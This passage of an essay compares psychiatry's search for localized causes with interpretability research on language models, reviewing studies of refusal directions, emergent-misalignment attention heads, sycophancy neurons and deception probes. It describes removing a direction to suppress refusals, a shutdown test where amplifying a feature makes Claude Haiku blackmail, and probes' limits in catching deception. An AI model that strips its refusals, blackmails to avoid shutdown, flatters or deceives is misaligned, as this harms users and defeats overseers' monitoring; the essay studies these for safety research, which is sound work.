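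Only narcolepsy has an explanation localized to a few parts of the brain, because the missing cells form a small cluster in the hypothalamus. The antibodies in the encephalitis affect one type of receptor in many parts of the brain, and syphilis damages brain tissue widely. A researcher who looked only for an abnormal region in general paresis might have concluded that it had no simple cause. The bacterium explains why a man has delusions of grandeur, but not why he thinks he is Napoleon instead of the tsar. Likewise, researchers might find one change that makes a language model give harmful answers on many subjects, but still be unable to explain any particular answer.

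### The cases that left psychiatry

These successes are easy to overlook because other specialists now treat most of the patients. Doctors have long sorted disorders this way. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler's *The dappled nature of causes of psychiatric illness* (2012) describes how, in late nineteenth-century Europe, they labelled disorders with visible pathology "organic" and the rest "functional". If a disorder tends to leave psychiatry once someone finds its physical cause, psychiatry will look unsuccessful however well the search goes. Suppose researchers study 100 disorders, find a single cause for 15, and pass those 15 on to other specialties. Psychiatry then has 85 disorders and no successes, although the search succeeded 15% of the time. Anyone who uses psychiatry's record to predict how interpretability will do should count all 100 disorders.

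The sorting is not complete. Narcolepsy is still in the DSM, where low orexin in the spinal fluid can support the diagnosis. *What is the functional/organic distinction actually doing in psychiatry and neurology?* criticizes the assumption that the more "organic" a condition is, the less "functional" it must be, since brain damage, experience and behaviour affect one another. The selection effect also can't explain away the results for depression, which has stayed in psychiatry.

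Selection also makes some claims about psychiatry hard to test. *Toward a Philosophical Structure for Psychiatry* (Kendler, 2005) predicted that there would be no more "spirochete-like" discoveries that explain psychiatric disorders in simple terms. A spirochete is a type of spiral bacterium, and one species causes syphilis. Two years later, Dalmau and colleagues reported their discovery about the antibodies. This looks like a counterexample, because some people who seemed to have a psychiatric illness turned out to have a disease with a single, treatable cause. Kendler could reply that their disease was neurological all along. But if a disorder stops being psychiatric as soon as someone finds a simple cause for it, no discovery could prove his prediction wrong.

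When interpretability researchers find the circuit behind a behaviour, the behaviour stays in their field and still counts as one of their successes. Their record may instead be biased towards success, because they choose which behaviours to study and have good reason to start with simple ones.

### Causes at several levels

Kendler's prediction was one of eight propositions about how psychiatrists should explain mental illness. *Dualism and its place in a philosophical structure for psychiatry* quotes all of them. He held that the mind and brain affect each other, and that explanations at several levels are preferable to biological reductionism alone. He also called for "patchy reductionism", in which researchers explain the complex causes of an illness a little at a time. For example, a man's heavy drinking may depend on how his body breaks down alcohol, on his divorce and on the price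 of beer, each of which explains only part of it.

A careless pluralist can end up calling everything relevant. Kendler and Campbell (2008), in *Interventionist causal models in psychiatry*, try to prevent this with the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, C causes E if an intervention that changed C would change E, provided the intervention affects E only through C. Researchers can apply this test to a gene, a belief or a tax without knowing the mechanism or settling how the mind relates to the brain. If raising the price of alcohol makes people drink less, the price is a cause of how much they drink, even though it is outside the brain. A brain abnormality that correlates strongly with drinking is not a cause if changing it would make no difference to how much people drink.

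Kendler and Woodward (2021), in *Top-down causation in psychiatric disorders*, add the idea of a control variable, which they compare to a radio's tuning dial. A listener who turns the dial to choose a station changes physical states inside the radio that she may know nothing about. Kendler and Woodward think people can similarly change their own risk of illness, for example through religious beliefs or commitments to others, although they can't directly adjust their neurons.

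This approach is easier to apply to language models than to patients, because researchers can carry out many of the interventions. They can change a model's instructions, its training data, a direction in its activations or a single neuron, and each may be a cause of the same behaviour. Kendler's pluralism therefore applies well to these models, but it doesn't imply that localized explanations will fail. Under patchy reductionism, they should work for some behaviours and not for others.

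*Identifying Causes in Psychiatry* argues that interventionism fails when variables depend on each other in ways other than causation. This objection also applies to models. A patient's depression can't change without a change in the brain state that realizes it, so an experiment can't show which of them made the difference. Likewise, a researcher who steers a model along a direction changes thousands of neurons. If the behaviour changes, the whole pattern may be responsible, or only a few of the neurons in it. Unlike a psychiatrist, she can then change those few neurons alone, change only the others, and compare the results.

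## Do refusal and misalignment sit in a few parts of a model?

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind on refusal and emergent misalignment, and the results include the best evidence that a few parts can explain an alignment-relevant behaviour. Refusal is convenient to study because the first word or two of a chatbot's reply, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", usually shows whether it will refuse. Developers also add refusal late in training, so researchers can often compare the chatbot with a version of the same model that refuses much less.

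### From one direction to several

Andy Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* in 2024. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they suppressed a model's refusals of harmful requests by removing one direction from its activations, and made it refuse harmless requests by adding that direction.

This is a short explanation but still a population-level one, since a direction can run through thousands of neurons.

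Later studies found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model tested. Any mixture of them in positive amounts also controls refusal, so infinitely many directions work. This makes it harder to treat any one direction as the mechanism.

The directions also differ by the kind of request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees), where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all refusals share, while other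 features specific to each category shape the style of the reply.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar division in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Removing one category's component at a late layer changed some replies from "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings about the danger. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for recognizing that a request is harmful and for refusing it. A model that answers a jailbreak prompt may therefore still represent the request as harmful. Refusal looks like one behaviour but seems to involve recognizing harm, deciding whether to help and choosing the words.

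A direction could still have a localized source if a few attention heads produced most of it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identifies the heads that contribute most to a shared refusal direction. These heads sit in late layers in a Llama and a Qwen model but are more spread out in a Gemma model, and the paper does not treat them as a complete circuit. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), single heads had little effect on behaviour. Intervening on any of the three strongest heads turned only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals into answers, and none of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. Steering the whole residual stream at one late layer cut mistaken refusals from 55% to about 18%.

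### Layers 8 to 11

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for refusal in a model's weights instead of its activations. They took a model without safety training and replaced some of its weights with those of a safety-trained version. Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the original model had answered. The modified model refused 61 of them when it had all the safety-trained MLP weights, but only 8 when it had all the safety-trained attention weights instead.

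They then divided the 28 MLP layers into seven blocks of four and transplanted one block at a time. Layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) produced the most refusals, with 13, and the next highest block produced 11. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, but the concentration is mild, since an equal division of the 61 refusals would give each block about 9.

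The same block also came first in all six of their searches for the best combination of blocks, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. In two of those searches, however, it tied with other blocks on refusals and came first only because of a secondary measure of safe answers. In one of those two, no single block produced any refusals.

The blocks' effects do not simply add up. As the researchers added blocks in the larger test, refusals rose from 13 to 64 with six blocks, then fell to 61 with the seventh. That drop could be chance, but five of the six searches contained at least one drop. The combined effects of individual layers were even less predictable. On one set of 30 prompts, layer 8 alone produced three refusals, layer 10 alone produced two, and both together produced seven. On another set, they produced five and one separately and none together. Such small samples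 are noisy, but if the layers really interact like this, a list of each layer's separate effect can't explain refusal.

### Fifty neurons, or ten

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) ranked individual MLP neurons in 13 models by their likely influence on a behaviour, then intervened on the highest-ranked ones to see whether the behaviour changed. They tested eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

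Liu and colleagues found about 50 important neurons for refusal out of 350,208, but these mainly control how the model refuses. Disabling them changed the form of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests. Most often, the model replaced its stock apology with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three replies gave harmful help, all with disclaimers. In a much smaller test, they counted 12 of 14 replies as switching from refusal to compliance, but they generated only the first 60 tokens of each. The larger test is better evidence, and it suggests that whatever keeps the model from helping lies mostly outside these neurons. Liu and colleagues think it is spread across attention and the residual stream.

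Disabling the top-ranked neurons had no effect on six of the eight behaviours, including recalling facts, detecting mathematics and choosing between English and Chinese. The exceptions were refusal and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim). Liu and colleagues suggest that a few neurons become this important when later training opposes a tendency the model learned from ordinary text. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so tests on other behaviours, such as hallucination, would be stronger evidence.

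The effect also varied by model. Disabling 50 neurons reduced the preference for opening with a refusal by 61% in Qwen3-4B and 39% in Llama-3.2-3B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

The most localized result came from Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. The researchers asked it 30 factual questions, and after it answered correctly, they objected and suggested a wrong answer. It gave in 37% of the time, but never after they disabled 20 of its neurons.

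These ten neurons seem to help the model second-guess a statement, whether it is a user's mistake or the model's own correct answer. When Liu and colleagues disabled them and presented the model with 200 false claims, the share it corrected fell from about 52% to zero. When they doubled the neurons' output instead, the share rose to 88%. Calling them sycophancy neurons would therefore repeat the mistake of the "Donkey Kong transistor". In Qwen3-4B, the same kind of sycophancy was less concentrated. Disabling 50 neurons cut it from 60% to 17%.

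### Five attention heads in three misaligned models

Emergent misalignment affects answers on many subjects, whereas refusal is a narrow behaviour. Researchers usually study emergent misalignment in model organisms, models they train to show a trait. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations of extreme sports. When the three models answered 168 prompts about other subjects, another language model judged 27% to 35% of their answers misaligned.

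To find the attention heads involved, Haseeb and Tahir took 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the difference between its activations on the two kinds of answer to get a direction associated with misalignment. They then ran the original model, replacing the output of one head at a time with the output of the same head in the fine-tuned model. A head scored highly if this moved the activations at layer 23 in the misaligned direction. They kept the five highest-scoring of the 368 heads in the earlier layers of each model.

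Three heads were on all three lists. If each list were a random choice of five heads from 368, the expected number on all three would be

368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.001

All the selected heads were in the six layers just before layer 23. Even if heads were picked at random from the 96 in those layers, the expected number of shared heads would be only about 0.01, so the overlap is not a coincidence. But the three models started from the same weights, so the shared heads may partly reflect how the original model was organized.

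Next, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of the five heads in each model with those of the same heads in the original model. They had each model answer nine test prompts 16 times, with and without this change. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Model fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no heads restored | Five selected heads restored | Share removed | Five random heads restored |
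|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 75% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 73% | 42.6% |

The share removed is the drop divided by the starting rate, so for the medical model it is (38.9 − 22.9) / 38.9, or 41%. In the financial and sports models, five heads out of 576 account for about three quarters of the misaligned answers, and restoring random heads did not help. The medical result is weaker. Restoring random heads removed 14% of that model's misaligned answers, and restoring the selected heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 10.6 percentage points more than that, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2.

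Other checks suggest that the heads function similarly in the three models. Haseeb and Tahir transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one model to another and measured which of two prewritten answers the receiving model favoured. On average, the transferred outputs had 59% to 119% as much effect as the receiving model's own outputs. Restoring the five heads did not make the answers less coherent, and it changed the score on a 30-question mathematics test by at most one question.

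The main weakness is that the test used only nine prompts. Each condition produced 144 answers, but 16 answers to one question are weak evidence of how the model would answer other questions. The confidence intervals account for this repetition, but not for the possibility that the nine prompts are unrepresentative. The prompts also came from a set that the researchers had built from the medical model's own answers. Haseeb and Tahir did not repeat the training with different random seeds or try another architecture. They ranked only attention heads, although the fine-tuning had also changed the MLP layers, so some of the remaining misalignment may come from parts they didn't examine.

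### A poisoning or a depression?

Even if larger tests confirm the result, these models are unusual because their misalignment has one known and recent cause. Haseeb and Tahir produced it with fewer than 400 training updates, all from one kind of data. They fine-tuned with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction of limited complexity to each weight matrix. A small, uniform change like this seems more likely to have a short explanation than a trait that developed over a whole training run.

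The resulting model resembles someone with carbon monoxide poisoning more than someone with depression. The poisoned person may have a headache, nausea and confusion, but one exposure causes all of them, and the doctor can ask how the patient was that morning. Haseeb and Tahir had an even better baseline, an exact copy of the model from before the change. Depression can develop over many years from many small causes, and a psychiatrist has no healthy copy of the patient for comparison.

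A language model's tendency to deceive might likewise form gradually, from many documents and several rounds of feedback, each with a small effect. There might then be no earlier version that was both honest and equally capable, and so no healthy state to which five heads could be restored. Localizing the problem in a model organism doesn't show that localization would succeed in such a case, just as discovering the bacterium that causes syphilis didn't show that depression has a single cause.

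The inference would be stronger if fine-tuning mostly amplified something the original model had already learned, because misalignment that arose in other ways might then depend on the same parts. This idea has some support, since three different kinds of bad advice had their largest effects in the same heads. Some researchers think the common element is a harmful persona, but this experiment did not test that.

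Refusal falls somewhere between a model organism and an unintended trait. Developers train it on purpose. One of the safety-trained models that Zong and colleagues used had learned from only about 15,000 examples, yet its best block of layers produced only 13 of 100 refusals.

The second-guessing neurons are better evidence that ordinary training can produce a localized trait, because Liu and colleagues did not train Qwen3.5-2B to give in to users. But Qwen3.5-2B is very small, and the trait was more spread out in the 4-billion-parameter model. Size may not explain the difference, since the two models also belong to different generations of Qwen, and Liu and colleagues found that training method affected how concentrated such circuits were more than size did. Either way, ten neurons in a small model are weak evidence about the much larger systems that companies sell.

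### Can researchers read individual neurons?

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has argued more generally for explaining models by their individual neurons. Most researchers had come to treat single neurons as uninterpretable and had turned to sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata, who helped develop early methods for studying neurons, had shared this pessimism but reversed his position in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

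Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model with a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata says that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are interpretable in a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. He calls his essay a working hypothesis.

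Goodfire followed it in November with measurements on a 35-billion-parameter language model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

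Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron responds to questions about password cracking and to questions about the Bible. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

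Critics thought Cammarata had claimed too much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

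In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters makes a more specific criticism, which also applies to the November study. The blogger points out that the results depend on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns new to the model. This matters for safety because developers worry most about behaviour in unusual situations, and a neuron with one clear role in ordinary text might have another in a jailbreak. The 95% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, since it is easier to tell a relevant passage from a random one than from a similar one.

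Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, a model's behaviour may still have no localized explanation. The strongest 7.8% of activations in a large model are a great many, and they can belong to different neurons in different texts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, although most of those neurons had a readable connection to the fact. The explanation would then be readable but very long, as in the genetics of depression.

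### Changing a behaviour is not the same as finding its source

Even if a few parts of a model control a behaviour, they may not be where the model produces it. Cutting the nerves to a man's larynx would stop him from speaking, although the larynx does not compose his sentences.

The shared heads may pass on misalignment without causing it. Haseeb and Tahir restored a head by giving it the output it would have had in the original model. That output also depends on the original model's earlier layers, so a head could score highly just because it passed on a change that fine-tuning had made in those layers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method does not isolate the weight changes responsible. Restoring only the heads' own weights, and leaving the rest of the fine-tuned model as it is, could test this. If the model stayed misaligned, the heads would not be the cause.

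Liu and colleagues found signs of such a separation for refusal. They compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after its training as a chatbot. All the changes above their threshold were in the attention blocks, and none were in the 50 neurons their method had identified. They infer that training left these neurons alone and changed which signals reached them. That seems to conflict with the transplants by Zong and colleagues, in which MLP weights mattered far more than attention weights. But the two groups studied different models with different training, and many MLP changes could each fall below the threshold and still matter together. Training could also store a behaviour in one set of weights while researchers find it easiest to control somewhere else.

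A part's description may not show whether the part controls anything. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary work on features related to desperation in the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and can blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognizes the test and refuses to take part. Several features were activated by similar texts and promoted similar words, but only one made the model blackmail someone when amplified. That feature was connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it.

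The experiment shows that amplifying this feature can cause blackmail, but not that desperation would be the reason if a model blackmailed without steering. To test that, researchers would need to find a model that blackmails on its own and check whether it stops when they suppress the feature.

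## Do the mechanisms found in one model hold in another?

Many of psychiatry's disappointing markers looked convincing in the sample where researchers found them. The four biotypes of depression, for example, seemed well supported until another group repeated the procedure on new patients. Interpretability researchers face a similar test when they find a mechanism in one model and look for it in another that has different training data or belongs to a different family.

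### One direction for misalignment?

In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the directions associated with misalignment in models that had become misaligned through training on different narrow datasets. The results were encouraging. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, which means angles of less than 37 degrees. Two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so the agreement was not due to chance. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports that a direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in others.

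Li and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Olmo-3.1, on a wider range of data. Besides harmful advice, they used code with hidden security flaws and examples of the assistant professing unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content, so that a piece of medical advice became a function that returns the advice.

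| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

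The researchers then tested whether removing a direction found in one model would reduce misalignment in another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing a direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The researchers did not test a random direction for comparison, so the increase may have come from disturbing the model in general rather than from anything specific to insecure code. Either way, the remedy did not transfer, even though both models started from the same weights.

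### Does the training format explain the agreement?

The table suggests that two directions agree when their training data have a similar format. The directions for bad medical advice and a taste for recorder solos have a similarity of 0.80, although the two have little in common except that both are ordinary conversation. The directions for the same medical advice in two formats have a similarity of only 0.46.

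Part of this difference could be noise. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, and a direction is harder to estimate from fewer or weaker examples. But noise would tend to pull the similarities towards zero, so it would not easily explain why the similarity for aesthetic preferences as code was negative in every layer.

Behavioural evidence also supports the idea. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They trained a model on the harmful version of each dataset and tested it on all 12. Misalignment usually spread more strongly to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks on the same subject. The three datasets behind much of the earlier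 agreement all consist of advice and differ in subject, which usually limits the spread less than a change of task. The models in which Haseeb and Tahir found shared attention heads were also trained on advice, and all started from the same base model.

Format can't be the whole explanation, though. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on questions and answers that were harmless in context, such as advice to scientists to keep their research data. The models then gave similar advice where it was inappropriate, such as recommending that an app keep its users' private data. Bakman and colleagues repeated the experiment with data about gender equality and physical safety. The three resulting directions were nearly perpendicular, even though all the data consisted of questions and answers.

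This is weaker evidence against a shared direction than it may seem. The effect stayed mostly within the related subject, which is why Bakman and colleagues distinguish it from emergent misalignment. One would expect separate bad behaviors to have separate directions, but a broad tendency to misbehave might still have only one. The experiment does show that "misaligned" is too general a description for researchers to predict which direction they will find.

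### Transfer between model families

Different model families have activation spaces of different sizes, so researchers have to translate a direction from one before they can use it in another. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code and measured how often they put code into their answers to 115 questions unrelated to programming. The inserted code is a side effect of the training, and its frequency is only a rough measure of harmfulness.

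Within each model, subtracting its own direction removed between 21 and 51 of these answers. In three of the four families, random or perpendicular directions of the same length made almost no difference. Syed then fitted a linear map from each model's activations to those of each other model, and used it to translate the directions. In six of the 12 transfers, the translated direction removed between 13 and 46 answers. But random or perpendicular directions worked about as well, so these results are not good evidence of a mechanism common to several families. Syed suggests that the receiving models were sensitive to disturbance in general.

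He also trained a Qwen model on secure code in the same way. A classifier could distinguish the insecure-code model's activations from the original model's with 99.6% accuracy, but it did no better than chance with the secure-code model. The direction within a model therefore reflects what the model learned, rather than the effect of fine-tuning on code in general.

### A recovery that depended on length

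Differences in the training data can also create a false impression of how misalignment behaves over time. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. These results could be mistaken for evidence that misalignment is superficial and that a small amount of good data gives lasting protection.

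But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. So the first result had depended on the length of the answers, which has nothing to do with safety.

Recovery seems to be real. Askin and colleagues found that training on good data from almost any of their 12 datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Each dataset had 4,100 training prompts, so this result doesn't conflict with doubts about recovery from only 40.

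Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of misalignment that an earlier study had reported, a sudden change in the direction in which training moves the weights. They saw one such change about 200 steps into the first round, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later rounds. They tested only one base model, so the sign may still be informative in others.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

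A mechanism found in one model can fail to hold in another because it was never the only explanation that fitted the first. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available data can't determine its value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals the input.

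A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the network behaves as before. Here unit A alone, unit B alone, and the two together all pass the test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. To find the right answer, a researcher has to force one unit to 1 while the input is 0.

| | Normal output for inputs 0 and 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
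|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. The difference would matter to a developer who wanted to eliminate a behaviour, because if she removed only A, B would keep the behaviour going.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how common this can be in a trained network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logical operations such as "and" and "or", they found an average of about 536 consistent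 interpretations per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match their steps to the neurons. Each match passed a test in which the researchers changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked that both gave the same output. So even interventions may fail to rule out competing explanations if the explanations are flexible enough.

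When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained one network on several tasks at once, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four tasks. Language models are much larger but also perform far more tasks, so one can't simply extrapolate from these results. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are toys, but think anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to vanish in larger models should explain why it would.

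If two circuits both predict what a model will do in the cases that matter, either may be good enough for some purposes. But a researcher who finds a different circuit in each of two models may be wrong to conclude that the models work differently. Each model might contain both circuits, and the search method might have happened to return a different one each time.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some were bound to match by chance, and they had deliberately not corrected for this.

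*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The counterpart of the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

One of the paper's own experiments used BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They then replaced BERT's weights with random ones 100 times and trained new probes each time. The probes trained on the real BERT were not significantly better than these at any layer. Presumably much of the information is in the words themselves, since a review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and some of it survives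 random layers.

The proposed remedy is to compare every result with results from randomized networks. If B is the number of randomized networks, and r of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Some findings pass this test. The researchers trained probes on a small model, Pythia-160m, to read the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word vectors already contained much of this information, but probes on the final layers still did significantly better than probes on random layers.

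The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and list all the explanations that fit equally well. Comparing against randomized networks can't solve the problem of several explanations fitting equally well. In the two-unit example, A and B would each easily beat a random network.

These checks take little compute, since researchers can often run them without retraining a model. Psychiatrists can shuffle the diagnoses in a dataset, but they lack comparable checks because they can't scan a living brain that has normal anatomy and has never learned anything.

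### When one label covers several behaviours

A finding may also fail to transfer because the same label covers different behaviours in the two models. The diagnosis of major depression covers 227 combinations of symptoms, and "sycophancy" and "deception" may each cover a similar mix of behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a study in which experts consistently recognized unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours.

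In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of sycophancy: agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user. They also looked at agreement with true claims. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so if it accepted that 18 − 12 is 5, the cause was unlikely to be ignorance.

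In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for true agreement and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along any one direction strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two. The pattern was similar in a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model.

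The split therefore made the mechanisms clearer and more consistent between models. Stopping a model from flattering users will not necessarily stop it from accepting their mistakes. It is less certain what the direction for false agreement represents. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, so the direction may partly track whether the model represents its own statement as false. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation between sycophancy and dishonesty open.

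Splitting deception has helped less so far. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for deception on ten datasets. Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset scored over 99% on nine of the ten. A general probe, trained on a model told to pretend to be honest or deceptive, averaged only 69%. It scored 37%, worse than guessing, on one set of questions where the model was under pressure to lie.

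Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each. The best single probe averaged 72%. Choosing the most suitable probe for each dataset raised the average to 80%, but they chose after seeing the scores. With 23 types of prompt to choose from, this would raise the average somewhat even if the types had no connection to the deception in the datasets. Their tests on artificial data suggest that much of the gain is real when the kind of deception is known, but someone monitoring an unfamiliar model would often not know it in advance.

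*Rift* (2026) reports much better agreement. It compares models from three families by describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. What a probe learned to detect as deception was largely shared between families, between languages, and between role-play and a bluffing game. But every lie was a false statement about a simple fact, made at the researchers' request. This kind of deception may have a fairly uniform mechanism. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail on other kinds of lie, especially when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie.

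### Telling the possibilities apart

When a mechanism found in one model doesn't hold in another, the original finding may have been false, it may have been true only of the first model, or the two models may produce the same behaviour in different ways, which would be real multiple realization. A single failed transfer can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to repeat the test in the first model and search the second from scratch.

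| | First model, with new prompts and random controls | First model's mechanism in the second model | Fresh search in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | Fails | Fails | May find anything |
| True of the first model only | Works | Fails | Finds no comparable mechanism |
| Multiple realization | Works | Fails | Finds a different mechanism that also passes the controls |

The reliability of the last column depends on the search. A researcher who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place, and if she finds a different circuit, she may have missed a copy of the first. She can reduce the second risk by forcing each candidate on and off in both models, as in the two-unit example. If the models share a base, she can also swap the outputs of corresponding parts, as Haseeb and Tahir did, to see whether the parts do the same job.

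By these standards, the direction for bad medical advice in Olmo is probably a true finding, since removing it reduced misalignment in that model. Syed's controls support the insecure-code directions within their own models. It is less clear that the two kinds of training produce the same behaviour in different ways. One model recommends dangerous treatments and the other inserts code that nobody asked for, so "misalignment" may refer to two different behaviours. To test this, researchers could collect questions to which both models give the same kind of harmful answer, and calculate a new direction for each model from those answers alone. If each direction still worked only in its own model, that would be good evidence of multiple realization.

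## Do a model's bad traits share one cause, or do they sustain one another?

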